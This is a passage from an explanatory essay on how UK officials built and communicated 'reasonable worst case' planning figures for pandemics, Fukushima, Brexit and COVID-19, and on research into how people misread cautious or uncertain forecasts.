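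The forecasters start from the official forecast of the storm's track and strength and run hundreds of simulations of the surge, varying the storm to reflect the errors in past forecasts. If there were 500 equally likely simulations, the map would show a depth that the water exceeded in only 50 of them. Training material for forecasters from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, describes this 10% level as a reasonable worst case, not an absolute one. The center updates the map every six hours.

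A hospital manager who cannot accept a 10% chance of water exceeding the mapped depth knows to plan for a greater depth. The 10% applies to each location separately. If ten locations flooded independently, the chance of water exceeding the mapped depth in at least one of them would be 65%. The true chance is lower for places on the same coast, because they tend to flood together. Forecasters can also backtest the map by checking how often water exceeded the mapped depth, which over many storms should be at about a tenth of locations.

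British officials could not copy this method for pandemics, because only four had occurred in a century. Any quantile would have depended heavily on expert opinion, but officials already relied on that to choose the scenario. With an estimated exceedance probability, planners would have known how cautious the experts had meant to be.

### How two percentages became 750,000 deaths

The influenza scenario in the 2014 assessment shows how officials built such a figure. Under the Department of Health's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)*, up to half the population would fall ill. Up to 4% of those people would need hospital care, a quarter of them in intensive care, and up to 2.5% would die. For a population of 60 million, this means:

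- 30 million people with symptoms
- 1.2 million in hospital, including 300,000 in intensive care
- 750,000 deaths.

The calculation did not account for vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures. It also used a slightly outdated population figure. Britain had over 64 million people by 2014, and the same percentages would have given about 800,000 deaths.

The department acknowledged that combining the two high rates could be misleading and that they were "relatively unlikely" to occur together. On SPI-M's recommendation, it kept the figure of 750,000 for national planning, but it advised local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 extra deaths across the country. It advised an area with 700,000 people to consider planning for about 3,000 of these deaths over 15 weeks.

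Neither figure came with a probability that a pandemic, if one occurred, would exceed it. Multiplying high values makes the result more cautious than each value is on its own if the values are independent, as with the polluted well. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption here, because the department knew of no evidence linking how easily influenza spreads to how severe it is.

The department put the chance of the scenario at about 1 in 20 over five years, because one of the four pandemics of the previous hundred years had a similarly high death rate. This calculation counts pandemics with a high death rate, whatever share of the population fell ill. The chance of a pandemic that is both this deadly and this widespread must be lower, unless every pandemic this deadly also infects half the country. Officials also stressed that pandemics significantly worse than the scenario were possible.

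The 2016 assessment kept the figure of 750,000 deaths, and the public register based on it gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000. The 2019 assessment raised the figure to about 820,000 by applying the same percentages to a population of 65.6 million. For other emerging diseases, officials used the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus, as a model. The 2017 public register described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths, and the 2019 scenario still involved no more than a few hundred deaths. Planners therefore had a far larger scenario for influenza than for any other new infection, a gap that the COVID-19 Inquiry later criticised. Officials have since applied the old rates more widely. DHSC's *Pandemic R78* (2024), drawn from the classified assessment, uses 4% and 2.5% for a pandemic with no assumed route of transmission, as does an earlier Cabinet Office register.

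### Swine flu: 65,000 deaths or 457

The influenza scenario was tested in practice once before COVID-19, when swine flu, a new strain, reached Britain in April 2009. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response for the four UK governments in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). She found the response proportionate and effective overall, but was much less satisfied with the planning figures.

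The government gave planners three levels of deaths to prepare for: 55,000, between 210,000 and 315,000, and 750,000. In May 2009 the Home Office asked regions in England and Wales how ready they were. They were making progress towards the lowest level, although some areas had concerns. There were gaps at the middle level and larger ones at the highest, which the country had adopted as its worst case without having the means to bury the dead. Hine thought it wrong to imply that local services were ready for many more deaths than they could handle, and asked ministers to decide what level they would pay to prepare for.

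On 16 July the government published a reasonable worst case for the new virus of 65,000 deaths. It assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those who fell ill would die. About 30 people had died by then. Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, took care to tell journalists that the number was for planning, not a prediction. Some reported it that way, but many people believed that the government expected 65,000 deaths. Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. By 18 March 2010, there were 457 known deaths.

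This worst case was 142 times the actual outcome. A milder outcome does not by itself make a worst case wrong, but some of those involved had doubted this one from the start. Donaldson later told the parliamentary committee that his own "back of the envelope" estimate had been no more than a thousand deaths. He felt unable to dissent from the figure the scientists had agreed. Ferguson said that approval by the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office took three to four weeks, so the worst case was that many weeks behind the evidence when it was published.

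Hine found two technical reasons for the excess. The modellers had compounded their caution by choosing a pessimistic value for each input. They also did not know how many people had been infected, because many had few or no symptoms and never appeared in the statistics. With 30 deaths among 10,000 known cases, the death rate appears to be 0.3%, but if another 90,000 people had mild infections that went unrecorded, the true rate is 0.03%.

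Once the first wave had passed, the modellers had enough data to forecast the second very accurately. The government continued to release only planning assumptions, not these forecasts. Hine wanted the government to publish forecasts regularly, partly so that a single alarming number would attract less attention. She also recommended reconsidering the term "reasonable worst case", since it made an extremely unlikely outcome sound fairly likely.

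Hine described an alternative in which ministers act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. Like Peck's observational method for excavations, this works only if people can still change the plan in time. Vaccine takes months to make, so the government had signed contracts before the pandemic that let it buy between 30 million and 132 million doses. One dose per person turned out to be enough, but only one of the two manufacturers had accepted a break clause. She recommended more flexible contracts, which would make preparing for a severe pandemic cheaper if the pandemic turned out to be mild.

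### The call for "most probable scenarios"

In March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee made a similar criticism. According to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, wanted the government to explain the range and likelihood of different outcomes and make the public familiar with "most probable scenarios". People were likely to mistake a reasonable worst case for something that would probably happen.

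The committee also suspected that the scenario's assumed death rate was too low. It had heard that the rate, which Miller gave as 2%, was based on the 1918 pandemic, and that the National Health Service could not plan for a disease as deadly as bird flu. Miller objected that the cost of preparing had influenced a figure that should have come from the best evidence.

The government's definition excluded scenarios so improbable that planning for them would be likely to waste resources, which makes the cost of preparation part of the test for what counts as reasonable. A reader therefore cannot tell whether officials left out a deadlier pandemic because they thought it very unlikely or because they could not afford to prepare for it. There is a good case for not preparing for everything. On Jeffrey's view of the scientist's role, advisers would report the probability of the deadlier pandemic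 and ministers would openly decide not to prepare for it.

The UK Parliament's *Government response* (2011) notice announced a formal reply that May. The government agreed that it could do more, but deferred the question to an expert panel already working on the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*. In a September debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude said the panel considered the reasonable worst case essential for planning, but thought a most likely case might be more useful for communicating with the public. Maude agreed that the word "reasonable" made the scenario sound like something the government expected. He said ministers had published the 65,000 figure, which proved "way off beam", because no government wants to be found to have withheld an alarming number.

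Publishing both cases would have addressed that concern and the committee's. But the term is still used, and the 2026 guide describes a pandemic that makes half the population ill without also describing the most probable one. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) also uses a reasonable worst case for each risk, with a warning that it is not a prediction.

### Should Britons leave Tokyo?

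In March 2011, government scientists did prepare both cases. An earthquake and tsunami had cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and ministers needed to know whether British people should leave Tokyo, about 250 kilometres away. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, called a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 13 March. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013) reproduces the minutes.

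The scientists thought the improvised cooling of the reactors would most likely keep working, with only modest amounts of radioactive material escaping. In the reasonable worst case, the cooling would fail, a reactor vessel would burst, and the molten core would react with the concrete beneath it. The explosion would throw material about 500 metres into the air, the wind would carry it towards Tokyo, and rain would bring it down there. Even so, very little would reach the city, and residents could protect themselves by staying indoors while the plume passed. SAGE unanimously concluded that Britons did not need to leave.

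This was a good use of a worst case, because if the right decision is the same in the likely case and the worst plausible one, ministers can take it without knowing the probability of either. But the argument fails if something worse is plausible, and SAGE's first scenario left out the used fuel stored in cooling ponds beside the reactors. At the next meeting, the scientists considered an "enhanced" reasonable worst case, with releases from three reactor cores and from pond fuel equivalent to six more. They did not know exactly what was in the ponds, but they still expected very little radioactive material to reach Tokyo and kept the same advice.

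On 15 March Beddington told the British embassy that a reactor meltdown was the reasonable worst case and that "we don't think anything worse is going to happen", according to World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*. Two days later, the government advised Britons to consider leaving Tokyo. Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, reported that in less than 24 hours events had overtaken the worst case presented to the Cabinet, and that this had delayed the new advice. At a briefing recorded in the Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, Beddington said that at the start of the week the scientists had been concerned mainly about reactor meltdowns.

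The original conclusion about Tokyo held up, since the city received little radiation even though three cores melted. The scenario was less successful as a limit on what might happen at the plant. SAGE had no target probability, so it had no agreed point at which to stop adding failures, and the meaning of "reasonable" could change between Sunday and Tuesday. The method still remained standard. ADMLC (2014), a British committee on modelling the spread of airborne pollution, reported an exercise in which SAGE expected to develop and work with a reasonable worst case.

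### Base scenario or worst case?

In 2019 the government and a newspaper disagreed about whether a planning document contained a cautious figure. Operation Yellowhammer was the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In August *The Sunday Times* published a leaked Yellowhammer paper warning that 50–85% of lorries using the main Channel crossings might not be ready for French customs. The flow of lorries could fall to 40–60% of its normal level within a day, and some lorries might wait two and a half days to cross.

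Michael Gove, the minister responsible for no-deal planning, said that the leaked paper described a worst case. Parliament voted to make the government release the paper, and the version published on 11 September was headed "Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". Rosamund Urwin, the journalist who had obtained the leak, said that her copy was headed "Base Scenario" and that the text was otherwise almost the same.

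A base scenario usually means what planners expect, so the two headings imply very different beliefs about the queues. But officials may have meant only that every department should base its plans on the same assumptions, in which case both headings could have been honest. The text gave ranges without probabilities and no separate central estimate, so a supermarket deciding how much food to stockpile could not tell whether a 40% flow of lorries was the low end of what officials expected or part of a scenario they thought unlikely. Britain left with a withdrawal agreement in January 2020, so neither reading could be checked against actual queues.

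## The reasonable worst case during COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Britain in January 2020, the government had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. Officials began with the influenza figures and replaced them three times in the next six months. Some critics say the new scenarios overstated the danger and others say they understated it, and there is evidence for both.

### From 850,000 deaths to 520,000

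In *Planning assumptions*, an email exchange on 5 February, Van Tam, Whitty and colleagues (2020) discussed which death rate the government should use. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had noticed two in use. Ministers had already heard that half the population might catch the virus and 2% of those infected might die, which gave 660,000 deaths. The influenza plan's rate of 2.5% gave about 850,000. An official at the Government Office for Science replied that the SAGE scientists had too little evidence to depart from the influenza figures.

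Fifteen minutes later Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, wrote that he and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, would for now say "2-3 central estimate but wide uncertainty". He thought 2.5% implied a precision they did not have. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, agreed and hoped the rate might still come down to 1.5%.

In the influenza plan, 2.5% was a deliberately high death rate, but here it was the middle of a central estimate. A planner who saw it labelled "reasonable worst case" would have expected the true rate to be lower, while Whitty's wording suggested it could just as well be higher. If half of 66 million people were infected, the top of his range implied 990,000 deaths, more than the reasonable worst case.

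By early March, SAGE had a scenario for COVID-19 itself. *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (SAGE secretariat, 2020) compared it with the influenza scenario.

| | Influenza | COVID-19, 3 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 32.8 million | 32.8 million |
| Hospital patients | 1.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Patients needing ventilation | 328,000 | 781,000 |
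| Deaths | 820,000 | 520,000 |
| Vaccine | After at least six months | None likely during the epidemic |

The new scenario assumed that 80% of the population would be infected and 1% of those infected would die. In a population of 65.6 million, that meant 52.5 million infections and just under 525,000 deaths, which officials rounded to 520,000. The old 2.5% fatality rate had applied only to people who fell ill, whereas the new 1% applied to everyone infected, including those without symptoms. Among people who fell ill, the new rate was 1.6%, close to the figure Van-Tam had hoped for. But the scenario had three times as many hospital patients as the influenza one, and half of all cases would occur within three weeks.

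The 520,000 figure was less cautious than its label suggested. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people eventually infected, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at the start. SAGE assumed that *R* was 2.4, which gives a *z* of 88%, so an 80% infection rate was roughly what a modeller would expect if nobody did anything. The 1% death rate was not extreme either, since SAGE's modellers still put it at 0.8% in July, after allowing for a new treatment. The scenario was close to a central estimate for an epidemic without countermeasures, and it was cautious mainly because it assumed there would be none.

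### Birch's argument against relying on one scenario

Between 5 and 16 March, SAGE favoured slowing the epidemic without stopping it. There would be a single large wave, which would peak towards summer, when hospitals are less busy, and leave enough people immune to prevent another. On 16 March, modellers at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which meant cutting infections as far as possible and keeping them low. Schools closed on 20 March, and a national lockdown began on 23 March.

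Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, blames the delay largely on SAGE's reliance on one set of worst-case assumptions. Jonathan Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and his argument has six steps:

1. Some of the assumptions were very pessimistic. SAGE expected no vaccine or effective treatment, thought contact tracing would be useless once the virus was spreading in Britain, and assumed that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks. It assumed that half of households would obey quarantine and warned that even this might be unachievable.
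2. Other assumptions were optimistic. The reproduction number of 2.4 was towards the low end of serious estimates, which included 2.7 and a range of 4.7 to 6.6. SAGE also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.
3. Planners believed that preparing for the reasonable worst case would prepare them for anything milder.
4. In that worst case, suppression backfires. When restrictions end, hardly anyone is immune, and the virus returns at full force in the autumn.
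5. If a vaccine, contact tracing or lasting changes in behaviour turn out to be possible, suppression is far better than a moderate slowdown, because it keeps people alive until help arrives.
6. A milder case can therefore require a different strategy, so the belief in step 3 is false. A government that chooses its strategy for the worst case may bitterly regret it in a better one.

The optimistic assumptions made the epidemic look slower than it was. SAGE's draft of 4 March assumed that infections doubled every four to six days. With a five-day doubling time, infections multiply about 18-fold in three weeks, compared with 82-fold at 3.3 days, the figure SAGE had adopted by the end of March. Later modelling that Birch cites estimated total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 on 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million on 23 March, a roughly 90-fold increase.

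Mark Sedwill, then cabinet secretary and the most senior civil servant, was also worried about a second wave. On 12 March he wrote to his counterpart at the health department that presumably, as with chickenpox, they wanted people to catch the virus and become immune before the next wave. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) in November 2023 that he regretted the comparison and had never thought COVID-19 was as mild as chickenpox. His message closely matches step 4 of Birch's argument, although it does not show where he got the idea.

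SAGE may also have considered suppression so late because its modellers were unsure whether lockdowns were politically acceptable. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that this uncertainty had made them slow to study such radical measures. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report by the Inquiry's chair, quotes his evidence. If Edmunds is right, a wider range of assumptions about vaccines might not have led SAGE to consider suppression sooner, because the modellers would still have hesitated to study the measure that those assumptions favoured. Birch's account is compatible with this, since he thinks SAGE changed its mind mainly because long, repeated school closures had emerged as an option.

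### What Birch would do instead

Birch makes four proposals. Advisers should normally set out options without choosing between them, but in a grave emergency they may recommend one policy if it is the only robust way to avert a catastrophe. When people want to know how bad things could get, advisers should use a "globally pessimistic" scenario, in which every assumption is at the pessimistic end of serious scientific opinion. Strategy should aim for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and neither this scenario nor the reasonable worst case should dominate it. Advisers who recommend a policy should also describe the circumstances in which ministers would regret following it.

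The globally pessimistic scenario is meant to compound caution by combining pessimistic assumptions. For example, if each of five independent assumptions has a 5% chance of being too mild, the chance that all five are too mild is about 1 in 3 million. Birch accepts that such a scenario may be extremely unlikely, but would still use it for decisions such as how much protective equipment to order.

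Birch also considers the objection that Britain did suffer a terrible second wave, as SAGE had feared. The official count of deaths within 28 days of a positive test rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. He replies that this does not vindicate the original strategy, which would have accepted a far larger wave in 2020 to make the population immune. The winter wave came nowhere near producing that immunity, since infections rose again in summer 2021 even with a large vaccination programme under way.

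Considering more scenarios might also have caused further delay or false hope. SAGE could not put precise probabilities on the scenarios, but Birch thinks it could still have looked for policies that worked tolerably well in many of them. He concedes that no policy works in all of them. Suppressing the virus would be worthwhile if a vaccine arrived, but people might regret not having built up immunity earlier if a more dangerous variant emerged. Advisers must therefore set some scenarios aside, and he wants them to tell ministers which ones.

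This last reply is less convincing than the rest of the argument. It is hard to see how advisers could reasonably set aside a new variant but not a vaccine without judging how likely each was. Even a rough probability, labelled as a judgement, would give ministers something to challenge.

### Three worst cases and what followed

The government's planning scenarios made different assumptions about its own response, so they cannot all be compared with events in the same way.

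| Scenario | Deaths | Measures assumed | Official deaths in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2020 | 520,000 in one wave | None | No fair comparison, because a lockdown followed |
| 29 March 2020 | 50,000 from 30 March to early September | Restrictions stay in place, but compliance is poor | Fewer than 41,650 |
| 30 July 2020 | About 62,000 from September to February | New measures in mid-September and at the end of November | About 82,600 |

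For the second scenario, *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (SAGE secretariat, 2020) also gave an optimistic version, in which compliance was good and about 6,000 people died. It gave no central estimate. The official death total ended up below the worst case, but it missed many people who died without being tested. About 57,000 death certificates mentioned COVID-19 by early September, so deaths on that broader count roughly matched the worst case.

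Deaths at the peak far exceeded the reasonable worst case. The secretariat expected at most 2,700 deaths a week, but the official count soon averaged over 900 a day, or more than 6,300 a week. More people died in one week than in the whole of the optimistic scenario. The most likely reason is that both versions started with too few infections. If about 2 million people in England had caught the virus by 23 March and 1% of them died, those infections alone would have led to about 20,000 deaths. SAGE had varied compliance between the two versions but not the starting number of infections, which turned out to matter more.

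In July, *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (SPI-M secretariat, 2020) set out a scenario for the coming winter. Infections would double in August, double again by mid-September, hold steady until the end of October and quadruple in November, a 16-fold rise in all. Deaths would peak at 800 a day in late February and reach 85,000 between July and March. The secretariat warned planners about relying on a single scenario, since several other paths could lead to an equally bad winter. The document remained confidential until *The Spectator*, a political magazine, published a leaked copy on 29 October.

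Birch found it remarkable that a worst case included effective action by the government. SAGE's modellers, with the Cabinet Office, had assumed that unspecified measures would stop the rise in infections in mid-September, and they later wrote that ministers had agreed to this assumption. When the time came, ministers advised people to work from home but adopted none of the other four measures on SAGE's shortlist, and infections kept rising. Birch would let politicians tell modellers which measures they are willing to take, but not what effect those measures will have.

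From September to February, official deaths were a third higher than in the July scenario, despite two further lockdowns in England. Part of the difference came from the Alpha variant, which spread more easily and was not in the scenario. Daily deaths peaked at about 1,300 in January, compared with 800 in the scenario. A hospital manager who had treated the July figures as a maximum would have had too few beds and too little time to prepare.

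### Four thousand deaths a day

Two days after the leak, the government published much higher figures. On 31 October 2020, as Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England, Vallance showed a slide of winter scenarios from several research groups. Each group had assumed no change in government policy. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December, while the others peaked much lower. The curves were labelled as scenarios on the slide, but many headlines used the 4,000 figure.

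The lockdown began on 5 November, so nobody could check the projected December peak. But the curve was already too high at the beginning of November, showing about 1,000 deaths a day when England was recording about 200. The scenarios were about three weeks old, and the Cambridge group had since produced lower figures. Officials also corrected a separate slide, a six-week forecast, by reducing its upper limit for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000.

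On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected that the government had used the figures in public without publishing the data and assumptions behind them. It warned that this could confuse people and undermine confidence in official numbers. It did not say whether the scenarios were too high. If the government had published the assumptions, journalists could have seen that the highest curve was out of date.

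According to Hallett, politicians and the press then blamed the modellers when events did not match these "predictions". Ferguson told the Inquiry that critics portrayed the modellers as relentlessly pessimistic doom-mongers. Deaths in December could not have matched any of the curves because they all assumed there would be no second lockdown, though that does not excuse the use of old data.

Some critics object to the influence of worst cases in general. *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, an article in the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's newsletter Trust the Evidence, complains that modelling dominated risk assessment and let the worst case dominate the story of the pandemic. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the planning tables counted infections, patients and deaths but not the harm that restrictions would do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) quotes a government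 board which noted in April 2022 that officials still had no full risk assessment for such measures, although lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. Anyone weighing a lockdown in March 2020 therefore had a figure of 520,000 deaths from the virus but no comparable estimate of the harm a lockdown would do.

### Why modellers left out a mild Omicron

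The argument resumed in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. The SPI-M modelling committee published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day if ministers added no restrictions. On Twitter, Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, asked the committee's co-chair, Graham Medley, why modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had assumed that Omicron was as severe as the previous variant. Early reports from South Africa suggested it was milder.

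Medley replied that a mild scenario would not inform anything, because decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to decide something. He added that modellers generally modelled what officials asked for. Nelson concluded that the committee was leaving out outcomes that were just as likely but would need no restrictions.

Medley's answer makes sense for some decisions, such as hospital planning, because a hospital does not need a plan for a quiet January. But ministers were deciding whether to impose restrictions at all, so they needed to know how likely a mild wave was. Suppose new restrictions are worthwhile if deaths would otherwise reach 3,000 a day, but not if they would reach only 300. Ministers who give the higher figure a 90% chance should probably act at once, while those who give it a 5% chance may prefer to wait a week for better data. They cannot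 work out how likely the higher figure is from a range of bad outcomes without probabilities.

The government added no further restrictions in England, and deaths across the whole UK stayed below 300 a day, less than the lowest of the published peaks. This is a fairer test than those of 2020 because policy matched the modellers' assumption, although many people chose to see fewer people.

### What the Inquiry found

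The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. It was reasonable to plan for influenza, which experts across the Western world considered the greatest pandemic threat. But officials treated it as representative of all pandemics, and their only other scenario for a new disease, based on SARS, was far smaller. The Inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, and rejected the claim that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". It called the omission of a coronavirus pandemic from the scenarios a "fundamental error".

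The two scenarios also made different assumptions about countermeasures, which few readers would have noticed. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, because their effect would depend on the virus, but assumed in the other scenario that contact tracing would contain the outbreak. The gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 in the 2019 assessment therefore reflected different assumptions about the response as well as different diseases. According to the Inquiry, planners came to treat mass illness as inevitable and prepared to cope with it instead of preventing it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, called this a failure of doctrine. Whitty agreed only in part, because he thought the country also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

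The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. It also wanted them to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely disasters need plans too. The warning against ignoring rare events is sensible, but a longer list of scenarios makes probabilities more useful, because planners who cannot prepare for everything on it will have to choose.

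In the second report, published in November 2025, Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast, which estimates what will happen, and a scenario, which explores what would happen under stated conditions. Whitty said that people often mistook scenarios for predictions, although nobody had presented them that way. The modellers wrote explanatory papers and sent two colleagues to work part-time in the Cabinet Office, but the confusion persisted. Vallance wrote in his notes for 22 July 2020 that Johnson could not follow the idea of doubling times, which SAGE used to define the winter scenario it agreed eight days later.

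The term "reasonable worst case" added to the difficulty. Hallett describes it as the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. That fits the early March scenario of 520,000 deaths, but the scenarios of 29 March and 30 July both included restrictions, so a minister who relied on the definition would have misread them. Whitty also told the Inquiry that SAGE should have stated from the beginning whether it had high or low confidence in its advice, which it did only occasionally.

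Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* implies that the worst case had too little influence in February 2020, whereas Birch argues that it had too much in early March. All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people could be infected in the worst case, yet they did so little that Hallett calls February "a lost month". She cites an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Both criticisms can be right, because ministers could dismiss the scenario as remote while their advisers were using it to rule out suppression. The early March planning table included neither a probability, which might have corrected the ministers, nor an alternative scenario, which might have corrected the advisers.

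### The defence, and what has changed

Hammond defended the older approach before the Inquiry. She argued that no government can plan for everything, so officials should use risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needs, and then adapt them quickly to whatever happens. On this view, a scenario is a benchmark for general capabilities, and it does not matter much if the real emergency is different. She also said that her unit did not realistically have the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios.

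This defence works for capabilities that every severe pandemic requires, such as hospital beds and mortuary places, but not for those that the benchmark scenario doesn't require. The influenza scenario assumed mass infection, so planners had no reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts, and Britain had to improvise one in 2020. A second scenario in which such a system could contain a new virus would have exposed the gap, even if its numbers had been rough.

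The government's classified risk assessment of 2022 included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. The Inquiry welcomed this change but considered it unfinished. In a policy paper responding to the Inquiry's first report, the UK government said it had strengthened the assessment and brought in more outside challenge. Replying to the second report in March 2026, it said it had updated its crisis management guidance and drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who would make decisions and how.

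These plans may speed up the next response, but they do not change what the public figures mean. The 2026 National Risk Register still does not give a most likely case alongside its pandemic scenario. The classified version may contain more, but the hospitals, businesses and charities that plan from the public version cannot see it.

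## How people read a cautious figure

Ministers and journalists often took the COVID-19 planning scenarios for predictions. Psychologists have found similar misreadings in experiments about wind, frost and hurricanes, where readers had no political reason to misunderstand. Most of these experiments use weather forecasts, because forecasters can calculate real probabilities and ordinary people have to act on the forecasts. Some experiments measure what readers expect to happen, and others measure what they do or whether they trust the source. A format that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

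### How a worst case shifts expectations

In *Reducing Probabilistic Weather Forecasts to the Worst-Case Scenario* (2011), Joslyn, Savelli and Nadav-Greenberg tested many forecasters' belief that the public would benefit from knowing the worst case. In four studies, undergraduates made realistic decisions using forecasts of high winds or low temperatures. Those who saw only the worst case expected more extreme weather than those who saw both an upper and a lower bound, or those who saw no information about uncertainty. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from the number in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. A lower bound presumably pulls expectations the other way, which would explain why readers who saw both bounds did not share the bias.

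People can stay anchored to a high early figure even after it is corrected. *Weather Warning Uncertainty* reports two experiments in which people watched a sequence of hurricane warnings on video and then judged the approaching storm. They generally overestimated the threat if a category 5 warning, the most severe kind, appeared anywhere in the sequence, even if later warnings had downgraded the storm. The size of the effect depended on what the researchers asked them to judge. If people respond to planning figures in the same way, many who heard the first worst-case figure for swine flu deaths in 2009 would still have expected too many deaths after officials lowered that figure.

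### Three amounts of snow

The US National Weather Service's *Snow Amount Potential* maps give the expected snowfall alongside a "high end amount", with a 1 in 10 chance of more snow, and a "low end amount", with a 9 in 10 chance of more. Four forecast offices tried the idea in the winter of 2014–15, according to *The Winter 2014-2015 Probabilistic Storm Total Snowfall Forecast Experiment*. *Summary of Decision‐Maker Focus Groups, Simulations, and User Journey* (2018) reports that 80 offices were producing the maps three winters later, and that 64 of them showed the maps to the public. The service now offers them across the contiguous United States and Alaska, still as an experimental product.

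These labels are unusually complete because they give the chance of exceeding each outer figure, but the explanations around them are less careful. In one example, the National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Snowfall* guide gives Jackson, Wyoming, an expected 2.5 inches, a low end of 1 inch and a high end of 4 inches. It calls 1 to 4 inches "the range of possibilities", although there is a 1 in 5 chance that the total will be outside it. It also uses "most likely" and "expected" interchangeably, so readers cannot tell whether 2.5 inches is a mode, a median or a mean.

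National Weather Service training slides describe the high-end amount as a "reasonable worst case" and aim it mainly at emergency managers. According to the slides, such amounts have a 10% chance "of occurring", but 10% is the chance of exceeding them. The slides also report that the Fort Worth office stopped displaying temperature ranges because many people took them for the day's high and low.

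### Mistaking a range for a forecast

Joslyn and Savelli's *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes the same mistake in their own laboratory. Participants saw a forecast temperature with a bracket showing the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key defined each number, 36% of participants thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low.

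The researchers then tried to prevent the error by changing the design. They drew the bracket with broken lines, blurred its ends, put the key inside the forecast and added a separate line to show the day's real rise and fall. In another version they turned the bracket round so that people would read the central forecast first. They also tried replacing the bracket with a single temperature and a plus-or-minus figure. People kept making the mistake. When the researchers gave the same information as text alone, 94% of participants correctly identified the high and low temperatures.

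The misreading led to worse decisions about heat and frost warnings, although the bracket and the text produced decisions of similar quality overall. Both formats had an advantage over a single number. People who saw only one temperature imagined a range of their own, which was wider than the range expected by those who saw the 80% interval.

Joslyn and Savelli suspect that this mistake is more common outside the laboratory. In most experiments, participants can tell from the instructions or questions that the display is about uncertainty, which warns them against the mistake.

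### Professionals make the same mistake

Joslyn and Savelli report that a third of the professional weather forecasters in one experiment misread a colour-coded chart of the probability of rain. They thought a stronger colour meant more rain, when it meant a higher chance of any measurable rain. Almost half of a group of expert users from emergency management, farming, water supply and energy misread climate outlooks. They took a grey area on the map, which showed the probability of near-normal temperatures, to mean that temperatures would be normal.

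Experience may improve people's decisions more than their reading of charts. In a shipping exercise using forecasts of ice thickness, experts made more economically rational choices than non-experts, but they also inferred more uncertainty from the same charts.

Professionals can also let severity influence the probability they report. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* gave forecasters in Southeast Asia hypothetical weather hazards with numerical probabilities, such as 10–30% or 60–80%, and varied how serious the impact would be. The severity affected which likelihood category they communicated. A reader who then adds a margin for severity may be counting it twice.

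There is less evidence about how officials respond to a figure labelled as a worst case. The 2011 anchoring studies used undergraduates, and the main experiments on trust used members of the public. Advisers can correct a minister's misunderstanding, but ministers see far more figures and have less time for each one.

### Deciding whether to act

A person can understand a forecast and still make a poor decision with it. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) describes a task in which participants decide each night whether to pay for salt on the roads. If the salt costs £1,000 and an icy, unsalted road costs £6,000, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 1 in 6. In earlier experiments of this kind, the most common mistake was to do nothing when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify the cost.

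People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature. Telling participants what to do improved their decisions only when the advice came with a probability. In three further studies, Grounds found that people who were better with numbers made better use of the probabilities, but that no group did substantially worse when given them.

The advantage may be smaller where a cautious figure matters most. Joslyn and Savelli review two experiments in which maps showing the probability of a tornado made people more inclined to protect themselves than an ordinary warning area did when that probability was above about 50% or 60%. At lower probabilities, responses to the two were similar. A planner who publishes a figure with a 5% chance of being exceeded is asking readers to act on a probability far below 50%.

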